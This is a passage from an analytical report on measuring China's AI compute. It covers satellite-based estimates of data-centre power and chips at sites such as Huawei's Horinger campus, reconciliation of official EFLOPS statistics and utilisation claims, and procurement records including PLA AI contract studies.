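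Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI first treated the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. The model also fails on buildings with no visible fans, such as those built to Amazon's standard design, even though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

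A second formula gives the power of the whole site, including cooling:

total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

Peak power usage effectiveness is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Comparisons between sites should use the same measure, because an operator that quotes total power can seem to have 40% more capacity than an equally large one that quotes IT power.

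The next step is to turn IT power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overheads)

For a chip that Nvidia doesn't make, the overheads together multiply its power needs by 1.74, so a chip rated at 800 watts needs almost 1,400 watts, including its share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking around it. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner is thought to have bought a few months before the building opened. Multiplying the number of chips by the H100e per chip then gives the site's compute.

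### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI says that about 80% of its estimates of IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 200 megawatts, that means about a one-in-five chance that the true value is below about 143 megawatts or above 280.

In two cases Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exact. In others, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value from another source, such as a known number of chips. But the errors were larger before Epoch AI adjusted the model, partly to fit these same sites, so new sites would be a harder test. Based on product specifications alone, the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

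The factor of 1.4 is probably too optimistic for China, since none of the checks that Epoch AI describes involved a Chinese site. Chinese operators may buy different equipment or install more spare units, and many of the largest sites are in Inner Mongolia, where cooler air lets the same chiller remove more heat than it would in Texas. The model may still work just as well in China, because it relies on physical measurements that don't depend on the country.

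### Huawei's Horinger campus

Epoch AI's most thorough study of a Chinese site covers a Huawei campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. The table shows the campus's development as recorded in *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a record with dated entries that uses seven high-resolution images.

| Date | Visible evidence | IT power in use (megawatts) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins in three zones | 0 | 0 |
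| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete, Building 4 nearly so | 0 | 0 |
| 11 June 2025 | Fans turning on Building 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1, a crane still over Building 4 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Fans turning on Building 4, cars parked in front | 87 | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Fans turning on Building 5 | 170 | 81,000 |

An analyst can tell from a still image that a fan is turning because many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart. A moving blade is in a slightly different place in each colour, which leaves coloured ghost images in the combined picture. Vapour above a cooling tower also indicates that water is carrying heat away. Parked cars are weaker evidence that a data centre is operating because they may belong to construction workers, so Epoch AI uses them only alongside turning fans and a finished exterior.

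These signs show that a data centre has started operating, but not how much of it is in use, because a few fans would run even if most of the racks were empty.

The cooling equipment also led Epoch AI to leave a third of the campus out of its count of AI capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes nearly identical three-storey buildings in all three zones. One roof in the North zone had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the roof beside it had no visible cooling at all. Nothing changed there for at least six months. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so buildings with so little cooling probably hold ordinary servers. An estimate based on floor area would have counted them as AI capacity.

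The remaining four buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power, according to Cottier and Bye. This is much higher than the 170 megawatts in the table because one of the four buildings wasn't yet running and Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the capacity is in use. At 76% use, 286 megawatts becomes 217, almost exactly the 216 that Epoch AI projects once the fourth building opens in December 2026.

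The 76% is a reported rack occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area, a development zone with other tenants, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. If they were full, the August estimate would rise from 81,000 H100e to about 107,000, and if they were half full it would fall to about 53,000.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. They infer this from Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months between sale and use. Assuming that the chips are Huawei's is safer here than at most Chinese sites, because Huawei owns the chips and would be unlikely to fill its flagship campus with a competitor's. They also cite Huawei documents that describe the campus as equipped with servers designed mainly for training and running large models. The number of 910Cs is plausible too, since it is about 11% of those Huawei had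 sold by the end of March 2026, but a much larger number would also have passed this check.

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction in the power estimate alone would give 58,000 to 113,000, so the published interval evidently includes other sources of error.

### The comparison with Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye compare Horinger with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put it at 1,112,000 H100e and 946 megawatts in August, so Horinger had about 7% of its compute. Even the top of Horinger's interval would be 13% of Colossus 2's compute. By late November, Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 had risen to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger's percentage to 5.5%.

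On the August figures, the American site had 5.6 times as much IT power and got 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt, giving it about 14 times as much compute in total. Huawei could close the power gap by filling more buildings. The gap in compute per megawatt depends on its chips, and the next generation may widen it. Building 6 at Horinger, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use the 950DT, the version with more memory bandwidth, and again applies the 76% occupancy rate. On these assumptions, the building would add 135 megawatts and 37,000 H100e. That is a little over half as much compute per megawatt as in the 910C buildings, partly because the newer chip is slower at 8-bit arithmetic.

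The gap looks smaller when measured in time. The world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 was a Google site in Nebraska with about 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest sites. Horinger reached that size two years later. But the largest site's compute has doubled every seven months, and at that rate a site two years behind would have about a tenth as much compute as the leader.

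### Ulanqab and Zhangbei

Horinger may not be the largest Chinese site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100e at a campus that the data-centre landlord VNET owns in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) gives 32,000 H100e for an Alibaba site in Hebei, the province around Beijing. The last column of the table below shows each site's compute divided by its IT power.

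| Site | IT power (megawatts) | Assumed chips | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | Mostly Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 476 |
| VNET Ulanqab | 221 | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 557 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 189 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 946 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same IT power, but Horinger's estimated compute is two and a half times as high, almost entirely because of the chips each site is assumed to hold. If Ulanqab held H20s instead of 910Cs, its estimate would fall from 123,000 H100e to about 42,000. If Zhangbei held 910Cs, its estimate would rise to about 94,000 and the two sites would change places. Changing the assumed chip therefore changes an estimate about threefold, much more than a 1.4-fold error in the power estimate would.

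Measuring compute in H100e undervalues the H20 for running models. Epoch AI's figure for Zhangbei assumes 213,211 H20s, according to a copy of the dataset published by Globaia (2026). Together, these chips can read about 853,000 terabytes a second from memory. The 160,000 or so 910Cs assumed at Ulanqab would manage about 512,000, and Horinger's chips about 349,000. On these assumptions, Zhangbei has the least compute for training of the three sites but is the best for some kinds of inference.

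Horinger and Ulanqab also differ by about 17% in compute per megawatt, although Epoch AI assumes mostly the same chip at both. Horinger's few 910Bs explain only a small part of the difference. Epoch AI's estimates imply nearly 1,600 watts for each 910C at Horinger and about 1,380 at Ulanqab, including the equipment around the chip. Patel and colleagues' estimate for Huawei's CloudMatrix system implies about 1,460 watts per chip. All three figures are reasonable, but an analyst who used the same one for both sites would get a smaller gap.

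#### Which chips are at Ulanqab?

VNET's tenants normally bring their own chips. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as both owner and user of the chips at the campus, but marks each entry "speculative". VNET has said only that the campus is meant for large language models and handles training-related work.

The dates raise some doubt about the 910Cs. According to Epoch AI, all 221 megawatts were running by December 2025. With the four-month delay that Cottier and Bye use, Huawei would have had to sell the 160,000 chips by about August. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made around 800,000 AI chips of all types in 2025. If production was even through the year, this campus would have taken about a third of Huawei's output up to August.

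That is possible for a customer as large as ByteDance. But by ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025 and needed somewhere to put them. Filling the campus would have taken about 280,000 H20s, or about a fifth of the total. The campus could also hold a mixture of the two chips, and an analyst could not tell from images of the roof which chips were inside.

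The answer affects how far behind China seems to be. If Ulanqab reached 123,000 H100e in December 2025, it was less than ten months behind the first American site of that size, Colossus 1, which had reached 200,000 the previous February. If it had only 42,000, Horinger is a better guide to the delay, which is about two years.

Epoch AI has weaker evidence of operation at Ulanqab than at Horinger. It assumes that each Ulanqab building began operating three months after its exterior was complete, and reports no moving fans or vapour. It also does not mention a discount for empty racks. A 76% occupancy rate would reduce Ulanqab's 123,000 H100e to about 93,000, not far above Horinger's total.

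Its projection of 700 megawatts and 388,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2027 needs even more caution. The images support the growth in power, since nine buildings were finished or under construction and one of the newer ones had all its chillers by May 2026. But the projection implies that the new buildings will provide as much compute per megawatt as the old ones. If they hold 950DTs with the same power needs as those expected at Horinger, they would add about 131,000 H100e instead of 265,000.

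#### Snow at Zhangbei

A satellite image from December 2025 shows Alibaba installing new chillers at Zhangbei. There was snow in some, but not all, of the fan openings on two of the buildings. Epoch AI concluded that the snowy units were idle, because warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow. It counted three buildings as operating, with 85 megawatts and 16,000 H100 equivalents.

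It then assumed that the other three would be ready by 3 January 2026, less than two weeks later, which doubled the estimate. The December image is the latest that Epoch AI lists for the site, so half of the 169 megawatts is still a forecast, although Alibaba has probably finished the work by now.

### What is harder in China

Analysts studying American data centres seldom have to rely on satellite images alone. Owners normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and local governments often publish the application, which gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes the building plans. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

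Company filings can also help check capacity estimates. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's prospectus later described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts. Huawei publishes nothing similar about Horinger. The best local document Epoch AI cites for the campus is a government announcement that Building 2 completed its acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. This helped to date the building but not to measure it. Chinese authorities publish some investment approvals, but these describe what a company plans to build.

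Chinese landlords and their tenants make ownership harder to trace. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. ByteDance is private, and so are several of the largest landlords. The two listed in the United States, GDS and VNET, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. Even complete accounts from GDS and VNET would therefore leave out most of the capacity that ByteDance and Alibaba rent.

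Small data centres are another difficulty. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, an average of about 24 megawatts each, although some have far more. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives its usual threshold as about 100 megawatts when a site is complete. The threshold is lower outside the United States, but small sites are still harder to find and rarely justify the cost of repeated high-resolution images. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they may also occupy existing city buildings that show none of the usual signs.

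Most of the 24 gigawatts isn't AI capacity, and high vacancy means some of it isn't in use. Everlyn and colleagues say published estimates of the Chinese total differ by a factor of 15. Their building-by-building model may well be the best available, and it identifies tenants, which Epoch AI often can't do. But SemiAnalysis sells the model to clients, so outsiders can't check the individual entries.

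Epoch AI's public database began with 13 American sites, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of the September data, shows three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building.

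Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100e, some 13% of the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts for all AI chips inside China. Adding Huawei's campus at Wuhu in eastern China would raise the share to about 18% if it is the same size as Horinger. Cottier and Bye think it probably matches or slightly exceeds Horinger. They searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and reviewed several of the leading candidates in depth, so there may not be many more sites of this size. But most of the chips are elsewhere, so adding up the sites that analysts have found cannot give a national total.

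Images can also be out of date, because a site can change a great deal between two purchased images. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies routinely complete 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months, though the first buildings at Horinger and Ulanqab took about 20 and 15 months from land clearing to operation. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image of Ulanqab dates from May 2026. Chinese state media sometimes fill such gaps by accident. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) includes a drone photograph of a VNET site in Ulanqab taken on 10 September, four months after Epoch AI's image.

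### Sites that don't exist yet

DeepSeek reportedly plans to build its own data centre in Ulanqab. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* repeats a Bloomberg report that the site would be roughly one gigawatt and could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The details come from unnamed people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the report.

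According to TechNode (2026), which also cites Bloomberg, DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips there to run models, and has no current plans to train on them. At about 0.5 H100e each, the chips would equal 80,000 H100e, roughly the same as Horinger in August 2026. If the power per chip matches what Epoch AI expects at Horinger's Building 6, they would need about 280 megawatts. That fits TechNode's statement that the order would fill only part of the site.

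The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI forecasts for 2026, and that forecast already looks too high. A complete gigawatt of 950DTs would provide only about 270,000 H100e, a quarter of what Colossus 2 had at a similar power in August. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, so later Chinese campuses are likely to have the same disadvantage.

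A site can also be partly unbuilt after its official opening. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported that the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026, and called it China's largest AI computing park. The article gives a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, twice the power of Colossus 2 at that time, but doesn't make clear how much was running on opening day. Cottier and Bye did not include the campus among those likely to match Horinger three months later, though they may not have examined it closely. A high-resolution image would show how many cooling units Envision has installed out of those needed for 2 gigawatts.

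## Official capacity statistics

Satellite images cover only a few large sites. The Chinese government publishes the only counts that claim to cover every site in the country. Officials report a national total for "intelligent computing power", the combined speed of servers built around AI chips, in either EFLOPS or PFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS).

### Who publishes the totals

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announces figures at press conferences. The National Data Administration (NDA), founded in 2023 to coordinate data infrastructure, publishes its own. The last column of the table shows each total divided by 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second, an H100's peak speed at 16 bits.

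| End of | EFLOPS | Publisher | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | NDA | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | NDA's research institute | 2.42 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | 2.62 million |

The December figure comes from the NDA's annual "Digital China" report, released on 8 June 2026. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) gives it as 1.59 million PFLOPS at FP16, the 16-bit format. MIIT's figures up to June 2026 are also at FP16. The newest total, reported in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), has no stated precision but appears to continue the same series.

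The NDA's and MIIT's capacity totals no longer agree. In August 2025 the NDA's head put the total at 780 EFLOPS, within about 1% of MIIT's figure for June, according to China Daily (2025). For June 2026 the NDA's institute gave a total about 10% above MIIT's, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. Mixing the two series can therefore distort the growth rate. MIIT's September total was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. Comparing that with the NDA's December figure of 1,590 gives an increase of 536 EFLOPS in one quarter, followed by only 292 in the next. If the NDA's total was already 10% above MIIT's in December, MIIT's own figure would have been about 1,450, and growth would have been much steadier.

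### How officials count

The ministry's think tank, CAICT, is behind at least some of these numbers. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025) attributes the 788 EFLOPS to CAICT's own index. An earlier translated document, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), describes two ways of counting:

equipment total = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped × average speed of that year's servers)

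infrastructure total = sum of the capacity of all data centres

CAICT calculated the equipment total from shipment data from the market research firms IDC and Gartner, assuming that every server runs for six years and is then retired. For 2021, this gave 202 EFLOPS for servers of all kinds, compared with an infrastructure total of 140 EFLOPS. The other 62 EFLOPS could have been in offices and small machine rooms, or already out of use. MIIT now announces its AI total alongside the number of data-centre racks in use, so that total is probably an infrastructure total.

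Data collection is becoming more automatic. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that ten provinces had connected their platforms to a national one by August 2025. The engineer Gao Wen, quoted in IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), said that a live database supplied to the NDA covered 70% of the country's computing resources by July 2026. Automatic reporting should reduce clerical errors, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to audit the total. MIIT's announcements don't break the total down by chip or owner.

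Figures from before 2025 belong to a different series, measured at 32-bit precision, at which AI chips are many times slower. Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites MIIT's total for the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS, of which 90 were intelligent computing. Comparing that 90 with the 788 of June 2025 would wrongly suggest that AI capacity grew almost ninefold in six months. IDC and the server maker Inspur had already put China's AI capacity in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, as 谷 reported.

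An outsider can't easily convert the old figures either. For 2021, CAICT put the combined capacity of about 500,000 AI servers at 104 EFLOPS "converted to FP32", or 208 trillion operations per second per server. A server with eight A100s, Nvidia's best chip at the time, performs only 156 trillion at ordinary 32-bit precision, so CAICT must have used some other conversion rule.

### What the H100 conversion assumes

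The arithmetic for the end of 2025 is:

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Most AI chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the result is comparable with the usual 8-bit H100e. Dividing a 16-bit total by the H100's 8-bit speed would wrongly halve the result.

The answer is right only if operators also reported dense speeds, the reported chips are installed and working, and each chip is counted once. If operators copied Nvidia's advertised figures instead of dense speeds, the total could be up to twice the true one. Qingdao, in Shandong, shows how double counting could happen. 郑 and 王 give the city's own capacity as about 8,283 PFLOPS, but say its scheduling platform can call on more than 33,000. Most of that capacity is presumably elsewhere and would be reported there too. It is unknown whether the national total includes such duplicates.

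Even a correct total would be a sum of theoretical speeds, spread over hundreds of separate sites.

### The "6,000 times" claim

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post described a possible "dark pool" of Chinese computing power. The Star reprinted the article as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a headline that suggests analysts had missed almost all of this capacity. The article compares MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS with the total for Chinese machines on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that those machines totalled about 0.3 EFLOPS.

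The Top500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a 64-bit calculation, while MIIT adds up theoretical speeds at 16 bits. According to the article, the two aren't directly comparable, and 1,882 EFLOPS would be an estimated 120 to 230 EFLOPS at the Top500's precision. That is probably still too high, because some AI chips have almost no 64-bit capability. Nvidia's H20 is roughly 150 times slower at 64 bits than at 16, while the article's conversion assumes a factor of 8 to 16.

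Differences in numerical precision therefore explain only part of the 6,000-fold gap. The rest, a factor of about 400 to 700 using the article's conversion, arises because the Top500 covers different machines. Owners submit their supercomputers voluntarily, China had stopped submitting its best ones, and most commercial AI data centres in any country don't take part. The same comparison would also suggest a dark pool in the United States. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone had about 1,100 EFLOPS at 16 bits in August 2026, about 600 times the figure for El Capitan, the American supercomputer that led the ranking when the article appeared.

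Two months later, a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the list in first place with more than 2 EFLOPS, as Singh describes in *China's exascale push against GPUs*. LineShine alone would cut the ratio from 6,000 to under 1,000, even using MIIT's higher June total. Analysts' "current estimates" were also far above 0.3 EFLOPS. ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China comes to about 1,800 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision.

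### East Data, West Computing

Much of the official capacity belongs to "East Data, West Computing", a programme the government launched in February 2022 to process data from the crowded eastern provinces in inland regions with cheap power and cool air. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a plan for eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. In China Daily's *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026), a data-centre manager near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, says that electricity there costs about two-thirds less than for projects in Beijing.

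By mid-2026 the eight hubs had nearly 90% of the country's AI capacity, according to the NDA's institute. Three of the hubs are in the east, and MIIT places 55.9% of the capacity in eastern provinces and 32.6% in the west.

Local governments publish totals too, usually without a precision.

| Place | Date | EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | May 2026 | 277 (AI only) |
| Guizhou | 2025 | Over 150, more than 90% of it AI |
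| Jiangsu | End of 2025 | 88, including 66 of AI |
| Beijing | End of 2025 | 60 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the national one. If the east already had 55.9% of the total at the end of 2025, it had about 890 EFLOPS. Beijing and Jiangsu account for about 125 of that, so the other eight eastern provinces would have to average 95 each. That is well above Jiangsu's 66, yet the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) presents the province as a leader. Some provinces probably use a different precision or leave out private companies' data centres, so adding up provincial figures is not a reliable check on the national total.

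Local officials have reasons to build and announce as much as possible. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) explains that their superiors assess them on investment, racks and PFLOPS, whereas companies care about the cost of running a model and the hours they can sell. An official's figures rise when a centre opens, even if it has no customers. Subsidies also encourage building. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered electricity discounts of up to 50% to large facilities with Chinese chips.

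The effect is clearest in the plans. Ningxia, a small western region, had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, but its Zhongwei cluster aims for 800 by 2027, which Hanso thinks is unfeasible. Guizhou had 55 EFLOPS in 2024 and a target of 150 for 2025, and then announced that it had passed 150. A total so close to the target is worth checking against a second source, though Guizhou may have built what it planned. The evidence against local officials concerns overbuilding and inflated ambitions, and doesn't show that they report chips that don't exist.

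Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS (about 280,000 H100e) at the end of 2025, roughly 17% of the national total. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reports that the region plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, and that projects in operation account for 7.46% of this, or about 55 billion yuan. If the remaining money bought capacity at the same price, Inner Mongolia would end up with about 3,700 EFLOPS, more than the whole country had in September 2026. That would take over four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip output for Inner Mongolia alone. The plan is therefore evidence of what officials want, but very little evidence of what will be built.

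### Idle capacity

Chinese commentators often say that 60%, 70% or 80% of the country's AI capacity is idle, but these figures frequently refer to different things. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) distinguishes five meanings of "utilisation", from whether a rack contains any equipment to whether the owner has paying customers. It traces the 80% figure to a JPMorgan report about data centres in general, many of which have no AI chips.

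| Measure | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in use, all computing facilities | 71.4% | MIIT, June 2026 |
| Racks in use, three western clusters | 34–41% | Beijing industry association, 2025 |
| Chip-hours used, as a share of those supplied | 36.8% | CAICT, for 2025 |
| Useful output, as a share of rated speed | 30% | Tencent Cloud manager, 2026 |

CAICT gives the most specific figures. It counted about 3.8 billion chip-hours supplied in 2025 and 1.4 billion used, or 36.8%. But 434,000 chips available all year would supply 3.8 billion hours, and ChinaTalk counts more than 4 million AI chips in China. Even allowing for chips that arrived during the year, CAICT's count seems to cover only part of the stock, perhaps the capacity that operators offer for rent. Multiplying the national total by 36.8% would therefore not give a valid estimate of the capacity in use.

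The 30% figure doesn't mean that 70% of the chips are switched off, although Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reads it that way. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud obtained it by multiplying two averages:

rated speed × 0.6 for efficiency × 0.5 for load = 30% of rated speed

Only the second factor concerns idleness. Even DeepSeek's H800s, presumably busy around the clock while training V3, reached only 35% of their 16-bit peak.

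The averages also hide large differences between centres. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), one of the newest accounts, from late October, reports that centres with Nvidia or Ascend chips are nearly full and have sold their planned expansions in advance, while most centres with lesser brands stand idle. Among medium-sized centres of about a thousand chips, the best reach 60–85% utilisation, but many that are state-owned or in western China reach only 25–45%. Alibaba's chief executive said that hardly a single card in its cloud servers was idle. Even a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Communist Party's propaganda department now says that shortages and idle capacity exist side by side (王, 2026, *算力供给*).

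Customers avoid the empty centres because they would have to adapt their models to unfamiliar chips, and because connections can be slow and expensive. 郭 notes that data can take 100 milliseconds to travel between some regions and Shanghai, too long for many live services. Hanso reports that a fast private line from west to east costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three-quarters of the total cost of a job. In response, Zhongwei now pays builders only once they have found clients and installed equipment.

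郭 also estimates that China is about 17% short of high-end AI capacity, but this compares demand for all of 2026 with supply in June. By September the official total had passed the demand estimate. The shortage can still be real, because a surplus of unpopular chips doesn't help a developer who needs Ascends. 郭's contrast with North America, where only 1% of data-centre space is vacant, is also unfair. The comparable Chinese figure is the 29% of racks not in use, not the 63% of unused chip-hours. Companies elsewhere also leave chips idle. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) reports a VentureBeat survey from the third quarter of 2026 in which 79% of respondents said their AI chips were idle at least half the time.

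Demand for AI services provides a rough check on the official capacity figure. The NDA's head, quoted by Fujian provincial government (2026), said Chinese users and companies were processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026. If the average model had 40 billion active parameters, that would take about 130 EFLOPS of continuous calculation, or 7% of the official capacity at the time. The share of chips in use must have been much higher, because chips that generate text spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, and the estimate excludes training, video and recommendation systems.

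Estimating capacity from use requires guessing the utilisation rate, and the result depends heavily on that guess. In a separate analysis, ChinaTalk estimated that China's AI workloads need at least 558,000 H100e. It then assumed that 20% of all chips are active at a time, which gives a stock of 2.8 million. The stock would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The 558,000 already includes an allowance for idle time, so dividing it by 20% probably counts some of that time twice. Average use calculated from ChinaTalk's own inputs is closer to 270,000 H100e, which would give a stock of about 1.4 million at 20% utilisation.

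## Public tenders, contract awards and project approvals

Procurement notices often identify the buyer, chips and price, which official capacity totals don't. Chinese government bodies, universities and army units publish notices for many of their purchases so that suppliers can bid. Private companies don't have to do this, so ByteDance and Alibaba rarely appear as buyers, even though they buy far more chips than any university.

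### From approval to delivery

A new data centre normally starts with a project approval, in which a local authority accepts a developer's plan for the site. The plan sometimes covers the chips as well. The equipment buyer then publishes a request for bids, often after a notice of intent. An award notice follows, with the winner's name and usually the price. Delivery comes last and leaves the fewest public records.

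| Document | Good evidence that | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Project approval | A local authority accepted a plan | Whether the developer has the money, chips or customers |
| Request for bids | A buyer wanted the item | Whether anyone could supply it |
| Award notice | A supplier agreed to provide it | Whether it arrived, and where it came from |
| Delivery record | The buyer received it | How much the buyer uses it |

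*China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes a typical award. On 17 July 2024, Tsinghua University in Beijing announced the result of project 20240597, a purchase of Nvidia H800 cards. Nanjing Gezhiwu Technology won, and had to deliver the cards within ten working days of signing and provide 36 months of service. The notice is good evidence that Tsinghua wanted the cards and had found a seller. The short deadline also suggests that the seller already had the cards in China or knew someone who did. But the notice came before delivery, so it can't confirm that the cards arrived.

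It isn't evidence of smuggling either, because legal sales of the H800 had ended only nine months earlier and a reseller could easily have had some left. An award for H100s is more suspicious, because ChinaTalk's count of legal sales includes none. Burgiss found such an award from April 2024, in which a state research institute in Guangdong bought ten H100s through a Shenzhen company.

### What the army buys

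Georgetown University's CSET has published a series of studies of purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA). For the first, which covered 2020, CSET's analysts found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in a sample of more than 66,000 records from army units and state-owned defence companies. That is 0.5% of the records, but many of the records weren't equipment contracts. An article in Breaking Defense (2021) by one of the study's authors gives the number of equipment contracts as 21,000, which makes the AI share of those contracts 1.6%. CSET's own figure, for contracts awarded from April to November, is 1.9%.

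The definition of AI matters even more. When CSET later compared Chinese and American military purchases in seven application areas, it counted only 119 Chinese AI contracts from the same period.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They searched for keywords, then asked a language model whether each notice concerned AI. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition of AI included drones, virtual reality and data collection. They found 2,857 notices with 1,560 different winners, and looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least twice.

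State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions hold eleven of the top fifteen places by number of contracts. Yet 243 of the 338 repeat winners, or 72%, are "nontraditional vendors", companies that don't report any state ownership. There are many such vendors, but each wins few contracts, as the table shows. The table's numbers of state-owned enterprises and their contracts are calculated from the study's other totals.

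| Type of organisation | Repeat winners | Contracts | Contracts per winner | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | About 10 | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 8 | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 3 | $170,000 |

The ranking also depends on how the researchers treated subsidiaries. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent, which reduced the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338. China Electronics Technology Group, the leading state-owned company, has 90 contracts under this method, but it includes dozens of research institutes and hundreds of subsidiaries, and one of those institutes won only seven. Ranking each institute separately would have produced more state-owned winners but placed them lower.

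McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies said about themselves, and they think many "nontraditional" vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. The most successful vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It separated from iFlytek in 2021, but iFlytek executives were still among its ultimate owners afterwards.

About three-quarters of the notices include a price, and those prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $268 million a year. CSET's 2020 study estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The two studies used different methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But military spending on AI is unlikely to have fallen by five-sixths, so either the earlier estimate was much too high or the published awards leave out most of the spending.

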